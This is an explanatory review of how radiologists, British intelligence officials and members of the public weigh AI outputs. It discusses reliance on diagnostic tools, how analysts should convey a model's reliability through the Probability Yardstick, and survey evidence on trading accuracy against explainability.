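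Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that doctors are more likely to question an output when the tool can reduce their uncertainty, when they have time, and when they have other rich images or records to check it against. This is plausible, but with only three groups, the researchers can't tell how much each condition contributed. They did not measure how many minutes the checking took, but they report that the tools made radiologists in all three groups take longer, even on simple cases, although vendors often advertise such tools as saving time.

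Lebovitz and colleagues also had no data on what happened to the patients, so nobody can say which group used its tool best. The lung radiologists may have found cancers they would otherwise have missed, or they may have reported more harmless nodules. Lebovitz and colleagues regard the breast group's habit of dismissing marks as a failure to combine human and machine knowledge. But if a tool's extra marks are nearly always wrong, dismissing them quickly is appropriate reliance. The breast radiologists could draw on years of experience to judge the marks, though they rarely learned about the cancers they had missed.

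Good labels did not determine whether doctors used a tool, either. Developers had trained both the lung tool and the breast tool on long-term outcomes, yet one group of radiologists relied on its tool and the other mostly ignored it. At the workstation, the radiologists mainly asked about the mark or the number in front of them. Where the labels came from seems to have mattered more to the managers, who had to decide whether the hospital should use a tool at all.

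### More recent evidence from radiology

Both studies took place at one well-funded American hospital in 2019, and the tools were early examples of their kind. Hospitals with fewer specialists might not have the time or expertise to investigate tools this way.

Newer work supports the managers' insistence on a local trial. In *Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* (2025), radiologists rated their confidence in AI highest, at 9.3 out of 10, when it had been tested on local data. The study's percentages fit a sample as small as 17 people, and the ratings are self-reported, so they don't show what the radiologists did in practice. But there are practical reasons to want local testing. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2025) describes a tool for detecting bleeding inside the skull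 that worked well for most patients but less well for those with surgical implants, mainly because metal distorts the scan. A neurosurgical hospital would have many such patients.

Two recent studies give some idea of who is right when a radiologist and a tool disagree, though both used fixed sets of images rather than everyday practice. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (2025) compared mammogram readings by radiologists in Singapore with those of an AI tool. The tool was right in 174 of 319 disagreements with consultants (55%) and in 560 of 838 with junior residents (67%). In most of these cases the doctor had missed a cancer.

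*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), a study of children with brittle bones, reported a very different result. At least five radiologists disagreed with the tool in 86 cases, and they were right in 76 (88%). The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because a majority of several doctors is harder to beat than one doctor. Even so, a radiologist would have done badly by always dismissing the tool in the Singapore study or always deferring to it in the fracture study. The Singapore result does not show that the breast radiologists at Urbanside were wrong to dismiss their tool, because that tool was an older product and test sets tend to contain far more cancers than ordinary screening, where a larger share of a tool's marks will be false alarms.

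False alarms remain a concern in daily practice. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026) surveyed radiologists who read scans remotely and had access to a tool for detecting bleeding in the skull. They asked about reliability, false alarms, disruption to work and legal worries, assuming that a tool's usefulness depends on all of these.

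Radiologists can also give a tool's result too much weight relative to what they know about the patient. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* examines how they combine an AI prediction with the patient's clinical history. Relying somewhat less on the history is reasonable, because it adds less once the AI has made the evidence from the image more precise. But the history's contribution fell by about 2.6 times as much as this would justify, and it fell too far in all but the most skilled groups. The radiologists still worked actively on the cases, but they paid less attention to the history and stayed closer to the AI's prediction. A radiologist could therefore examine every mark as carefully as the lung group did and still neglect something important in the patient's file.

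## Senior British officials given intelligence produced with AI

Senior officials who read intelligence assessments can rarely check the underlying material themselves, unlike a lung radiologist, who can enlarge the scan if she doubts a mark left by an AI tool. Agencies collect the raw material, analysts combine it with whatever else the government knows, and officials receive a short written judgement. If AI has produced part of the material, officials depend on other people to tell them how far they can rely on it.

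Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, commissioned a study of what analysts should tell senior officials who receive intelligence produced with AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation writes most of the assessments that senior representatives from across government review and endorse. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, carried out the study, and *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes the findings.

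The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts, staff who write assessments and other officials. In January 2024, 16 senior officials from a range of departments and agencies took part in a simulated election security crisis. They received outputs from a fictional but technically plausible classifier, and the researchers looked at what made the officials more confident in the outputs.

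### Who asked for what

| Request | Who made it |
| --- | --- |
| Details of the system's past use, its evaluation and its training | A minority |
| Confirmation from evidence that a person can interpret | The whole group |
| A technical expert in the room to answer questions | The group generally |
| A formal scheme for approving models and their outputs | Several |

A minority of the officials asked much the same questions as the hospital managers at Urbanside, who wanted to know how developers had trained and tested their tools. The other officials did not ask, but they were not necessarily satisfied. One said, "I know so little about AI," and did not feel confident enough to make a decision. Officials with technical knowledge led the conversation, and parts of it excluded those who lacked that knowledge.

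All the officials were uneasy about models whose workings nobody can interpret, and they examined the AI material much more critically than officials usually examine other intelligence. Some extra caution was reasonable, since the British government had long-established ways of vetting human sources but, according to Hughes and colleagues, no agreed minimum technical standards for AI systems. Too much caution could also cause mistakes, because an official who demands more proof from a model than from an informant with a worse record will sometimes trust the wrong source.

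The officials trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to establish the cause. They would use an AI result to start an investigation or decide where to collect more information, but would not take high-stakes action on it alone. This makes sense, because developers can test a detector against known answers. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), a guide from the British defence research laboratory, distinguishes puzzles, which have answers that analysts can check, from mysteries, such as a country's foreign policy in ten years' time. Whether a thousand accounts posted the same false story is a puzzle, but whether a foreign government arranged it to keep people from voting is closer to a mystery. Developers would struggle to collect enough settled examples of questions like the second to measure how often a model gets them right.

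Sixteen officials, like the 21 pathologists, are too few to show how common a request is. Hughes and colleagues give no counts, so "a minority" could mean anywhere from one to seven people. The officials also heard one another speak, so their opinions were not independent.

The officials probably made more requests for evidence than they would have in a real case, because the scenario was invented and nobody was harmed while they waited. With a real election and an hour to decide, some of them might have acted on less. They also had no experience of the classifier, whereas the breast radiologists at Urbanside had judged theirs from years of using it.

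Hughes and colleagues warn that the participants may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were observing them (the Hawthorne effect). Senior officials presumably want to look careful in front of their peers, which could lead them to ask for corroboration. That pressure is unlikely to make someone admit to knowing too little to decide, so that admission is easier to believe. The exercise measured what participants said they wanted to know. Hughes and colleagues do not report whether any of the information led to better decisions, or how a similar group would have reacted to the same material without any mention of AI.

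### What corroboration adds

Suppose the officials put the chance that a foreign state is behind a campaign at 80%, based on a classifier's output. A human source then reports that the state is responsible, and such a source is five times as likely to report this when it is true as when it is false. The odds rise from 4:1 to 20:1, a probability of about 95%. But if the source is only repeating what someone learned from the classifier, the report isn't independent and the probability should stay at 80%.

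Independence is harder to guarantee when AI is involved at several stages. Hughes and colleagues suggest that analysts could use AI to check sources against each other, and could compare the outputs of several models. But models trained on the same data may make the same mistakes, so their agreement may add little. The officials asked for evidence they could interpret, which helps, but even an analyst's clear summary of the classifier's output still depends on that output.

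Checking also takes time. Hughes and colleagues note that confirming AI outputs by hand could use up all the time the AI had saved.

A second source may also contradict the first. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) describes how the crew of the American warship Vincennes detected an approaching aircraft in 1988. Officers reported that it was descending towards the ship to attack, while its transponder identified it as a commercial flight. The crew gave more weight to the officers' reports and shot down the aircraft, an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Officials who ask for corroboration also need to know how much weight each source deserves.

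### From error rates to "highly likely"

Analysts may know many things that bear on a model's reliability, such as its error rates, its precision and recall at different settings, who built it and where its training data came from. Hughes and colleagues propose that analysts condense this information in stages as it moves towards the decision-maker.

Analysts would reduce the technical measures to the model's accuracy and its historic consistency, meaning how steadily it has performed in the past. They would combine these into one rating of "statistical confidence" and use it to help choose the standard terms in the final assessment. Officials would therefore not need to see the measures behind the rating.

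The terms come from the Probability Yardstick. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post in the Joint Intelligence Organisation with a team that sets standards for analysts, is responsible for it. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives seven ranges:

| Term | Approximate probability |
| --- | --- |
| Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
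| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

In the earlier example, the independent human source would change the wording from "highly likely" to "almost certain". PHIA prefers terms like these because most intelligence judgements aren't based on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is.

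Analysts also rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, according to how sound and stable its basis is. The rating depends on the sources, how rigorously analysts examined them, and how complex and changeable the situation is. Analysts can call an event "likely" with low confidence if one new report could easily change the judgement. A short statement alongside the rating explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from. A model's statistical confidence would influence both this statement and the choice of probability term.

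### Two models with the same rating

Condensing the measures can remove a difference that matters to the decision. Suppose two classifiers each flag ten accounts a week as run by a foreign state. The steady model is correct on 80% of the accounts it flags, and its errors are scattered at random. The erratic model is correct on 90%, but its errors all fall in one week out of ten, when it misclassifies a harmless craze as a coordinated campaign and is wrong about all ten accounts.

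The steady model is less accurate and the erratic one is less consistent, so an analyst might reasonably rate both "moderate".

| | Steady model | Erratic model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a particular flagged account is foreign-run | 80% (highly likely) | 90% (highly likely) |
| Chance that at least half of the week's ten accounts are | 99% (almost certain) | 90% (highly likely) |
| Chance for a second account, if a check confirms the first | 80% | 100% |
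| Chance for a second account, if a check clears the first | 80% | 0% |

An official deciding whether to ask a platform to remove one account is better off with the erratic model. The steady model is better for an official who is deciding whether to accuse the foreign government publicly and believes the accusation would hold up if at least half of the ten accounts are foreign-run. No single rating can rank the two models correctly for both decisions.

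How much corroboration the official needs also depends on the model. If the erratic model flagged the accounts, checking one of them by other means is enough to show whether the other nine were flagged correctly. With the steady model, she would learn nothing about the rest from that check, so she would have to ask for several. If she knows only that the model is "moderate", she can't tell how many checks to request.

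An analyst who knows both the model's record and the decision can avoid the problem by working out the 99% and the 90% herself and writing "almost certain" or "highly likely" about the accusation, which is just as brief. Information is lost when someone rates the model as a whole before anyone knows which decision will depend on it.

The record may also be out of date. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases, as new data grew less like their training data. A model could be rated as consistent and then fail when a foreign state changed its methods.

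### Why officials might still want one rating

Senior officials have little time, and they already accept analysts' confidence ratings for other kinds of intelligence. One participant in the study argued that if readers need skill to interpret a report, "it has gone wrong". Technical figures can be hard to understand for the people who most need them. The public inquiry into the pandemic heard that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had struggled with key terms, statistics and graphs in scientific advice.

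Hughes and colleagues also insist that the analyst who writes an assessment remains responsible for evaluating a model's error rates and allowing for them in the conclusions. This division of labour is sensible because the analyst has more time and can see the other evidence. Giving officials the error rates as well could lead them to count the same weakness twice. If an analyst has already lowered a judgement from "highly likely" to "likely" because the model is erratic, an official who reads about the errors may lower it again.

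One interviewee warned that if an assessment described a particular AI tool at length, decision-makers might give that tool more weight and discard other sources. Participants generally agreed that most final assessments need only state that AI was used, and Hughes and colleagues add that even this may be unnecessary if AI played a minor part, such as helping to check a source. But the officials in the exercise were much more critical of AI material than of other intelligence. If they are told only that AI was used, they might discount a sound judgement because they have no way to resolve their concerns.

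Caveats have failed to reach British decision-makers before. In 2004, Lord Butler's review of the intelligence used before the Iraq war found that several key judgements had not properly reflected the limits of the underlying evidence. The government created the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) in response. A single rating for AI could cause the same problem if analysts stop mentioning weaknesses that the rating already includes.

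Ratings can also be hard to interpret. The National Intelligence University, which educates American intelligence staff, reports in a research note that confidence levels confuse both readers and analysts in the United States, where agencies define them differently. Critics there also complain of false precision. Britain has one set of terms and one evaluation tool, which should help with the differing definitions, but people can still disagree about what to do when something is "likely" under PHIA's ranges.

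Expressing probabilities in words rather than another format may matter less than it seems. Dreslin and Baweja describe a 2025 study by Dhami, Witt and De Werd in which analysts responded slightly better to verbal probabilities than to visual ones, but were inconsistent with every format. If the same reader can interpret "highly likely" differently from day to day, small differences between ratings won't reliably affect her decisions. A related problem arises when chatbots express doubt in words.

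### A plain summary first, with detail on request

The officials' technical knowledge varied so widely that Hughes and colleagues recommend a layered approach. The assessment would stay in plain language, and officials who wanted more detail could ask for a technical annex on the system's performance and limitations. Experts would offer a short, optional briefing before high-stakes meetings. The government would also run a formal programme to accredit AI systems that met minimum standards of robustness, security and transparency.

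Accreditation would mainly help officials who cannot evaluate the annex themselves, and may do less for the technical minority. Dreslin and Baweja cite Bedué and Fritzsche, who interviewed 12 expert decision-makers and found that certificates can raise novices' trust in AI but may lower experts' trust when the certificates look like marketing. Those experts would still want to see the test results behind the certificate.

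Some evidence supports letting readers choose how much detail they receive. The National Intelligence University (2023) describes two studies in which people performed better and were more engaged when they could adjust how much an AI agent explained its outputs. These people were working directly with the agent, but a minister who reads a finished judgement has less opportunity to learn which details are useful.

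The same monograph found that people who considered themselves non-experts were more likely to accept the agent's recommendations when it presented them differently each time. The recommendations concerned user interface settings, a very different subject from national security. Still, if changing the presentation can make people more willing to accept advice, analysts have a good reason to keep the plain summary in the same format in every assessment.

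Readers also have to recognise that they need the optional detail. The official who felt too ignorant to decide would probably not have asked for the model's precision, or known what to do with the figure. An annex could make group discussions less equal. In the exercise, the technically confident officials already led the conversation, and they would have an even greater advantage if they alone had read it.

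Analysts can reduce both problems by moving any technical fact that could change the decision into the plain summary. For the erratic model above, it would be enough to add one sentence saying that when the system makes a mistake, it is usually wrong about every account it flags that week. The official can act on that without understanding machine learning. Details such as the size of the training set can stay in the annex unless they affect the case.

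The annex is useful even if no official reads it before the meeting. PHIA (2025) requires assessments to be auditable, with full references to the evidence behind each judgement. A record of how the model performed, and how the analyst turned that into a probability term, would let a later reviewer check whether a warning was lost in the process.

### What analysts would have to know

Under these proposals, analysts would do most of the technical interpretation, so they would need much of the detail that officials could leave aside. CETaS had studied analysts two years earlier, in 2022. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, that study recommended tailoring explanations to the reader's expertise, since data scientists need different explanations from analysts and oversight bodies. Technical explanations of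 machine learning tended to concentrate on the mathematics. Anna Knack, the study's lead author, said one challenge was giving users the right amount of technical information about a model's performance so that they kept an appropriate level of trust.

The study also recommended that analysts help test models and the screens that display them. Testing could expose a misunderstanding before it reaches an assessment. For example, if analysts took a model's score of 0.8 to mean an 80% probability when it was only a ranking, they could choose the wrong term from the Yardstick every time.

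The people Dstl's researchers spoke to asked more basic questions about whether they needed AI at all and how they could tell if a system was any good. The second question is particularly hard to answer in intelligence work. Dstl had tried to measure AI's effect on analysts through experiments, but found this less helpful than it had hoped. Analysts seldom learn what would have happened if the government had acted differently, and few people are available for controlled tests. This also limits the proposed rating, because nobody can calculate a model's historic consistency on questions whose answers never become known.

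Dreslin and Baweja, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, reviewed research on how people respond when AI systems state their uncertainty. They conclude that users benefit most from learning both that a system is uncertain and why. An analyst who knows that a classifier is unsure because the posts are in an unfamiliar dialect can ask a speaker of that dialect.

But most of the studies they reviewed did not involve intelligence analysts, and they say it is still unclear how analysts interpret uncertainty from the large models that now write text and classify images. They planned to interview analysts at four American national laboratories and show them outputs that expressed uncertainty in different ways. They had not begun the interviews when they published their review in July 2025.

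Hughes and colleagues had asked PHIA to develop standard wording for the limitations of AI and to decide when assessments should disclose that AI had contributed. PHIA's March 2025 explanation of the Yardstick and confidence ratings does not mention AI. Analysts could still apply it to a model's output, since PHIA already asks them to evaluate their sources and explain what remains uncertain. But one analyst might treat a model as a weak source that lowers confidence, while another might treat the same model as a measurement that changes the probability.

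In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, an essay from June 2026 that has not been peer reviewed, Ellison (2026) still calls for basic training in AI. He argues that most analysts already use information that AI tools have helped to collect or process, and that many can't judge what those tools are doing. He thinks they should know what kind of question a tool can address, and whether it is the one their decision-maker needs answered. They should also know what data the tool learned from, and how closely it resembles the data in the current case. Finally, they should know whether an output is, for example, a description, a prediction or a causal claim, and what its limitations are.

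The first two overlap with what pathologists wanted to know about a diagnostic assistant, although the pathologists were describing their own needs and Ellison is saying what analysts ought to ask. The third relates to the officials' distinction between events and causes. A classifier may find that accounts linked to a foreign state became more active just before turnout fell. If an analyst presents this as evidence that the accounts caused the fall, the conclusion is unsupported even though the classifier is accurate, and the classifier's high rating will make the conclusion look stronger.

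Ellison also argues that analysts should not leave these questions to technical specialists, who may gain financially or professionally from overstating a tool's value. This is a problem for the expert briefings the officials wanted, because the person who knows a model best often helped build it. Hughes and colleagues would draw the experts from the government's network of scientific advisers, who are less likely to have built the model but may need more time to learn its weaknesses.

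## Members of the public asked to trade accuracy against explanation

Pathologists, hospital managers and intelligence officials use algorithms to help them make decisions about other people, while most members of the public are the people affected, such as when an algorithm helps decide whether they get a job interview, a loan or a transplant. Researchers have asked members of the public how much they want such decisions explained and how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation, with conflicting results. In Britain, 31 of 36 jurors chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes, although it offered no explanation. In a Danish survey about medical AI, respondents gave explanation three to four times as much weight as performance.

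### Ratings, and then a slider

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 American online workers read descriptions of twenty real uses of AI and rated how important it was for each system to be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating overall was 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. It was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between the half of participants who read that the AI made the decision itself and the half who read that it advised a person.

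Representative samples of Americans and Britons gave explanations almost the same average rating, 3.70 and 3.68. People in both countries rated explanations about one and a half points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and more than half a point higher when the AI shared out something scarce. Nearly all the scarce resources also involved high stakes, so the researchers separated the two in a fourth study, giving 84 people several versions of five cases, including vaccines, hiring and standby seats on flights. Higher stakes raised the ratings by about a third of a standard deviation and scarcity by about a fifth.

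In the fifth study, 261 people rated how much they cared about explanations from models that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. They cared slightly less when the model was more accurate, but the average rating never fell below 3.72.

Participants can rate explanations highly without giving anything up, so the last two studies made them trade explanation against accuracy. They moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable". On average, both the first group of 112 people and a representative American sample of 1,344 leaned towards accuracy. They leaned slightly further when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions in which people had valued explanations most. These results are compatible because people can want both accuracy and explanation more when a decision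 matters more, and the slider records only which of the two increased more.

The average preference for accuracy was modest in both studies, about a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral point, so many individual answers probably favoured explanation. In the larger study, the effect of stakes was 0.06 standard deviations, which Nussberger and colleagues describe as extremely small.

The ends of the slider also favoured accuracy, because a system that explains itself fully but is never right is useful to hardly anyone. The researchers defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, and they acknowledge that the word "mistakes" may have made accuracy seem more valuable. The slider had no figures on it, so we can't tell from the answers whether people would give up two percentage points of accuracy for an explanation, or twenty.

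### Five days with expert witnesses

van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, gave people far more time to think. In February 2019 they worked with two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry. The organisers chose 18 people for each, broadly matched to the English population, and paid them £500 for five days. The jurors heard expert witnesses, some of whom argued for one side, and discussed four scenarios in small groups. They then voted anonymously for one of three systems.

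| Scenario | Below expert accuracy, full explanation | Expert accuracy, partial explanation | Above expert accuracy, no explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The same 36 jurors voted in every row, so differences between jurors cannot account for the much stronger support for explanation outside medicine. In criminal justice, 15 of them accepted a system less accurate than a human expert in return for a full explanation.

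Jurors who favoured accuracy in the medical scenarios wrote about saving lives and not wasting kidneys. One juror noted that, according to the evidence they had heard, most stroke patients don't ask how doctors made the diagnosis. One group compared a transplant to winning the lottery, where you only need to know that you have won. Jurors who favoured explanation said it helps people learn and improve their prospects, and makes bias in a system easier to find and correct. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to prepare for the next application, but a patient waiting for a kidney can do little to become a better match.

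The recruitment result is the least certain. Fourteen of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle system, but the Manchester jurors, who heard the same witnesses, split evenly between all three. A third jury might have produced another result.

### How a choice survey infers what matters

Researchers use a choice survey, also known as a conjoint survey, to infer how important a property is to people from the choices they make, without asking them directly. They describe several products that differ in several properties, ask people to pick one, and repeat this with new combinations. They vary the properties independently, so if people keep picking products with a certain feature regardless of the other properties, that feature must matter to them.

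*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey that used this method with 1,027 Danish adults. Each respondent imagined that a hospital would use AI to diagnose them or suggest a treatment. They chose twelve times between three systems and "none of these". The systems differed in six properties.

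From the choices, the researchers estimated a score for each version of a property, which statisticians call a part-worth. Adding up a system's scores gives its total, and people are more likely to choose a system with a higher total. These were the scores for the four properties that mattered most:

| Property | Version | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility | Doctor responsible for the decision | 1.900 |
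| | System responsible | −1.900 |
| Explanation | As explainable as a doctor's decision | 1.106 |
| | Less explainable than a doctor's decision | −0.270 |
| | No explanation | −0.836 |
| Discrimination | System tested for biased decisions | 0.602 |
| | Not tested | −0.602 |
| Performance | Significantly better than a doctor | 0.267 |
| | Somewhat better | 0.052 |
| | Equally good | −0.319 |

The usual measure of a property's weight is the gap between its best and worst scores, divided by the sum of all the gaps. The gap for explanation is 1.106 + 0.836 = 1.942, and the six gaps add up to 7.898, so explanation has a weight of about 25%. Responsibility has 48%, testing for discrimination 15% and performance 7%. The type of decision and the severity of the disease hardly mattered. The published weights are 46.8% for responsibility, 27.3% for explanation, 14.8% for testing for discrimination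 and 6.6% for performance. They match a calculation that uses only the best score for each property, and the order is the same.

The least accurate system in the survey of Danes was as good as a doctor, because Ploug and colleagues assumed that hospitals would not introduce a worse one. They acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have given performance more weight. A property's weight always depends on how much the options differ in it, so brakes would count for little in a survey about cars if every car had good ones. The results therefore don't show that Danes are indifferent to whether medical AI works.

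The scores can also be used to predict how people would choose between two systems. Under the standard formula, the chance that someone prefers system X to system Y is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is X's total score minus Y's. A system that is as good as a doctor and equally explainable scores 0.787 (−0.319 + 1.106). One that is significantly better than a doctor but gives no explanation scores −0.569 (0.267 − 0.836). If the two are otherwise identical, d is 1.356 and about 80% of people should choose the explainable one. This figure is approximate because the scores are averages over people with different tastes.

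But if the first system's explanations are worse than a doctor's, its total drops to −0.589, almost the same as the unexplained system's −0.569, and the predicted split is about even. The Danes valued explanations very highly when they were as good as a doctor's, but much less when they were poorer. The British jurors faced roughly this second choice when comparing the middle system with the most accurate one, so the two results conflict less than the headline weights suggest.

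They cared even more about who was responsible. A system scored slightly higher when a doctor was responsible and the other three properties were at their worst (0.143) than when the system was responsible and those properties were at their best (0.075). A survey that offers only accuracy and explanation cannot measure this preference.

### Choosing a system for others

In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025), Hunsicker, König and Langer asked 468 people to choose between three AI systems as if they were the organisation introducing one. The first system was right 75% of the time and fully transparent, the second was right 85% of the time and partly transparent, and the third was right 95% of the time and not transparent at all. Each person made one choice, about diagnosing an eye disease, screening job applicants,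 scoring credit or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme.

Like the jurors, people put more weight on accuracy in medicine. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.88 times as high there as in hiring or credit scoring, and 1.67 times as high as in criminal justice. But the setting and the study's other conditions together explained only about 4% of the variation in people's choices. The study's published model implies that, among people who saw error rates and did not have to justify their choice, about 41% would choose the 95% system in medicine and 27% in hiring. Among the jurors, the most accurate system got 86% of the votes for strokes and 92% for kidneys.

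Hunsicker and colleagues also compared two equivalent ways of describing performance. Some participants read that a system was accurate in 95% of cases, and others that it made errors in 5%. The wording had no significant effect on which system people chose, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Those who read the accuracy figures trusted their chosen system a little more.

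### Why the answers differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how much accuracy was at risk.

| Study | Least accurate option | Most accurate option | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nussberger and colleagues | Not at all accurate | Completely accurate | Modest lean to accuracy |
| van der Veer and colleagues | Below a human expert | Above a human expert | Accuracy in medicine, more explanation elsewhere |
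| Hunsicker and colleagues | 75% | 95% | Divided, with more weight on accuracy in medicine |
| Ploug and colleagues | As good as a doctor | Significantly better than a doctor | Explanation well ahead of performance |

The jurors had to accept a system that performed worse than an expert if they wanted a full explanation, whereas the Danish respondents could insist on explanations without accepting a system that performed worse than their doctor.

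Differences within a study, such as the jurors' votes on kidneys and criminal justice, may depend on what the person affected can do with the explanation. Someone can challenge a criminal justice decision that relies on a false record, but few patients could dispute the reading of a brain scan. Job applicants also have more reason than patients to want a check on the system. Patients and doctors usually want the same result, whereas an employer can do well out of a system that often rejects good applicants, as long as it finds enough others. This seems more plausible than the other two possible reasons, the range and the stakes. The range cannot account for differences within a study. Stakes don't explain them either, because a decision about someone's liberty is serious, and higher stakes had pushed people towards accuracy on the slider.

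This may be related to who bears the error. Jurors were choosing for a public service and considered losses to everyone, such as a wasted kidney. The Danish respondents imagined themselves as the patient, and people may want more explanation for their own diagnosis than for a stranger's. This is a guess, because none of the four studies put the same choice to people in both roles.

Deliberation may explain why the jurors' medical votes were so lopsided. Over five days they had time to consider what purpose an explanation would serve, and they heard that stroke patients seldom ask for one. The witnesses may also have swayed them. Van der Veer and colleagues ran both juries the same way, so no comparison group voted without hearing the evidence.

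Wording could have biased the results in different directions. The slider study associated inaccuracy with mistakes, while the Danish introduction warned that AI sometimes treats patients unjustly and can be hard to explain. The comparison of accuracy rates with error rates suggests that small changes in wording have little effect, but it didn't test warnings like these.

The choices had no consequences for the people making them, so the studies measure what people say they want, and only among options the researchers had thought of.

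### When people ask their own questions

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people in Austria with little or no experience of AI and let them decide what to ask. Half considered an algorithm for predicting job-seekers' chances of finding work, which the Austrian employment agency had commissioned but never put into use. The other half considered a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls. The participants included job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers, whom such a system could affect or who might have to use one.

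Each participant had to vote on whether to adopt the system, as if in a small referendum. Before voting, they could question the researcher for 15 minutes about anything they liked. They then received a list of typical questions about AI, collected from people who work in the field, and had another 15 minutes to ask more.

The participants asked 388 questions. Only seven were about how reliable the system's predictions were, and all seven came after people had seen the list, as did most questions about the training data. The participants did ask about mistakes and limitations without prompting, often in practical terms. One care worker, for example, wanted to know how quickly someone could report that a supposed fall was a false alarm.

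The questions depended on the system. People considering the wristband asked how to charge it and whether they could shower with it. People considering the employment algorithm asked which personal characteristics it used, and counsellors wondered whether they could still discuss a case with the job-seeker. Participants also asked, mostly about the employment algorithm, why anyone wanted to introduce the system. Neither an explanation of a single output nor an accuracy figure would answer that question. One job-seeker suspected that the system served the agency's interests rather than his or her own. Someone who believes that may find high accuracy worrying, because to them it only means that the system serves the agency well.

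Some wanted to know whether there was a right of appeal or a way to correct the result. This is close to the Danish respondents' concern with responsibility, since a person responsible for a decision can also change it.

The answers made nine participants more confident in their votes, but six felt they understood the system less well than before, perhaps because they had discovered how much they didn't know. Eleven of the 12 people who considered the wristband voted to adopt it. On the employment algorithm, five voted yes, six voted no and one declined to vote.

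The counts are not a reliable ranking of needs, because the sample was small, some people asked many more questions than others, and the list prompted a large share of the technical ones. But the interviews do show that when surveys ask people to choose between accuracy and explanation, they leave out the system's purpose and the means of correcting it, which people raise unprompted. Schmude and colleagues also found that some participants preferred to leave the judgement to someone else, including one who first wanted to know whether the researcher would have voted yes.

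### The argument that accuracy is enough in medicine

Whatever the public prefers, the philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should put accuracy first. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, and Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, both set out his reasoning before replying to it. It goes roughly as follows:

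1. What matters most to patients is that a diagnosis or treatment works. Knowing how it works is less important to them.
2. Medicine already relies on things nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood.
3. AI systems that are easier to explain tend to be less accurate.
4. Less accurate systems harm patients, because they miss diseases and lead to unnecessary tests.
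5. Unless a simpler system has benefits that make up for its extra errors, choosing it therefore puts patients at risk. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice".

Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that the jurors' medical votes support the claim about what matters to patients, but the Danish survey suggests the opposite.

The comparison with drugs is a good answer to anyone who wants to ban opaque systems altogether. Hatherley and colleagues point out that people can accept it and still prefer an interpretable system when there is one. The comparison also depends on the kind of evidence behind each. Doctors trust aspirin because of what happens to people who take it, and the equivalent evidence for an AI system would be the health of patients whose doctors used it. A good test score is weaker evidence, as the managers at Urbanside found.

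Most of the criticism concerns whether an accurate system makes patients healthier. Hatherley and colleagues argue that doctors may refuse to use a system they can't understand, in which case its accuracy benefits nobody. Even if this refusal is mere prejudice, developers have to take it into account. When doctors do use a system, the result depends on how they interpret its outputs and how patients respond.

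Buijsman, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, supports this by citing experiments on people working with AI. In one by Schemmer and colleagues, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 55.5% of the time without it and 53.9% with it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

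Ignoring good advice can't be the whole explanation. If a person accepts the system's answer in a random share of disagreements, her accuracy rises by that share times the difference between the system's accuracy and her own. Accepting it in 28% of disagreements should have added 0.28 × (86 − 55.5), or about 8.5 points. Either the system did worse than usual on these reviews, or people were more likely to accept its answer when it was wrong.

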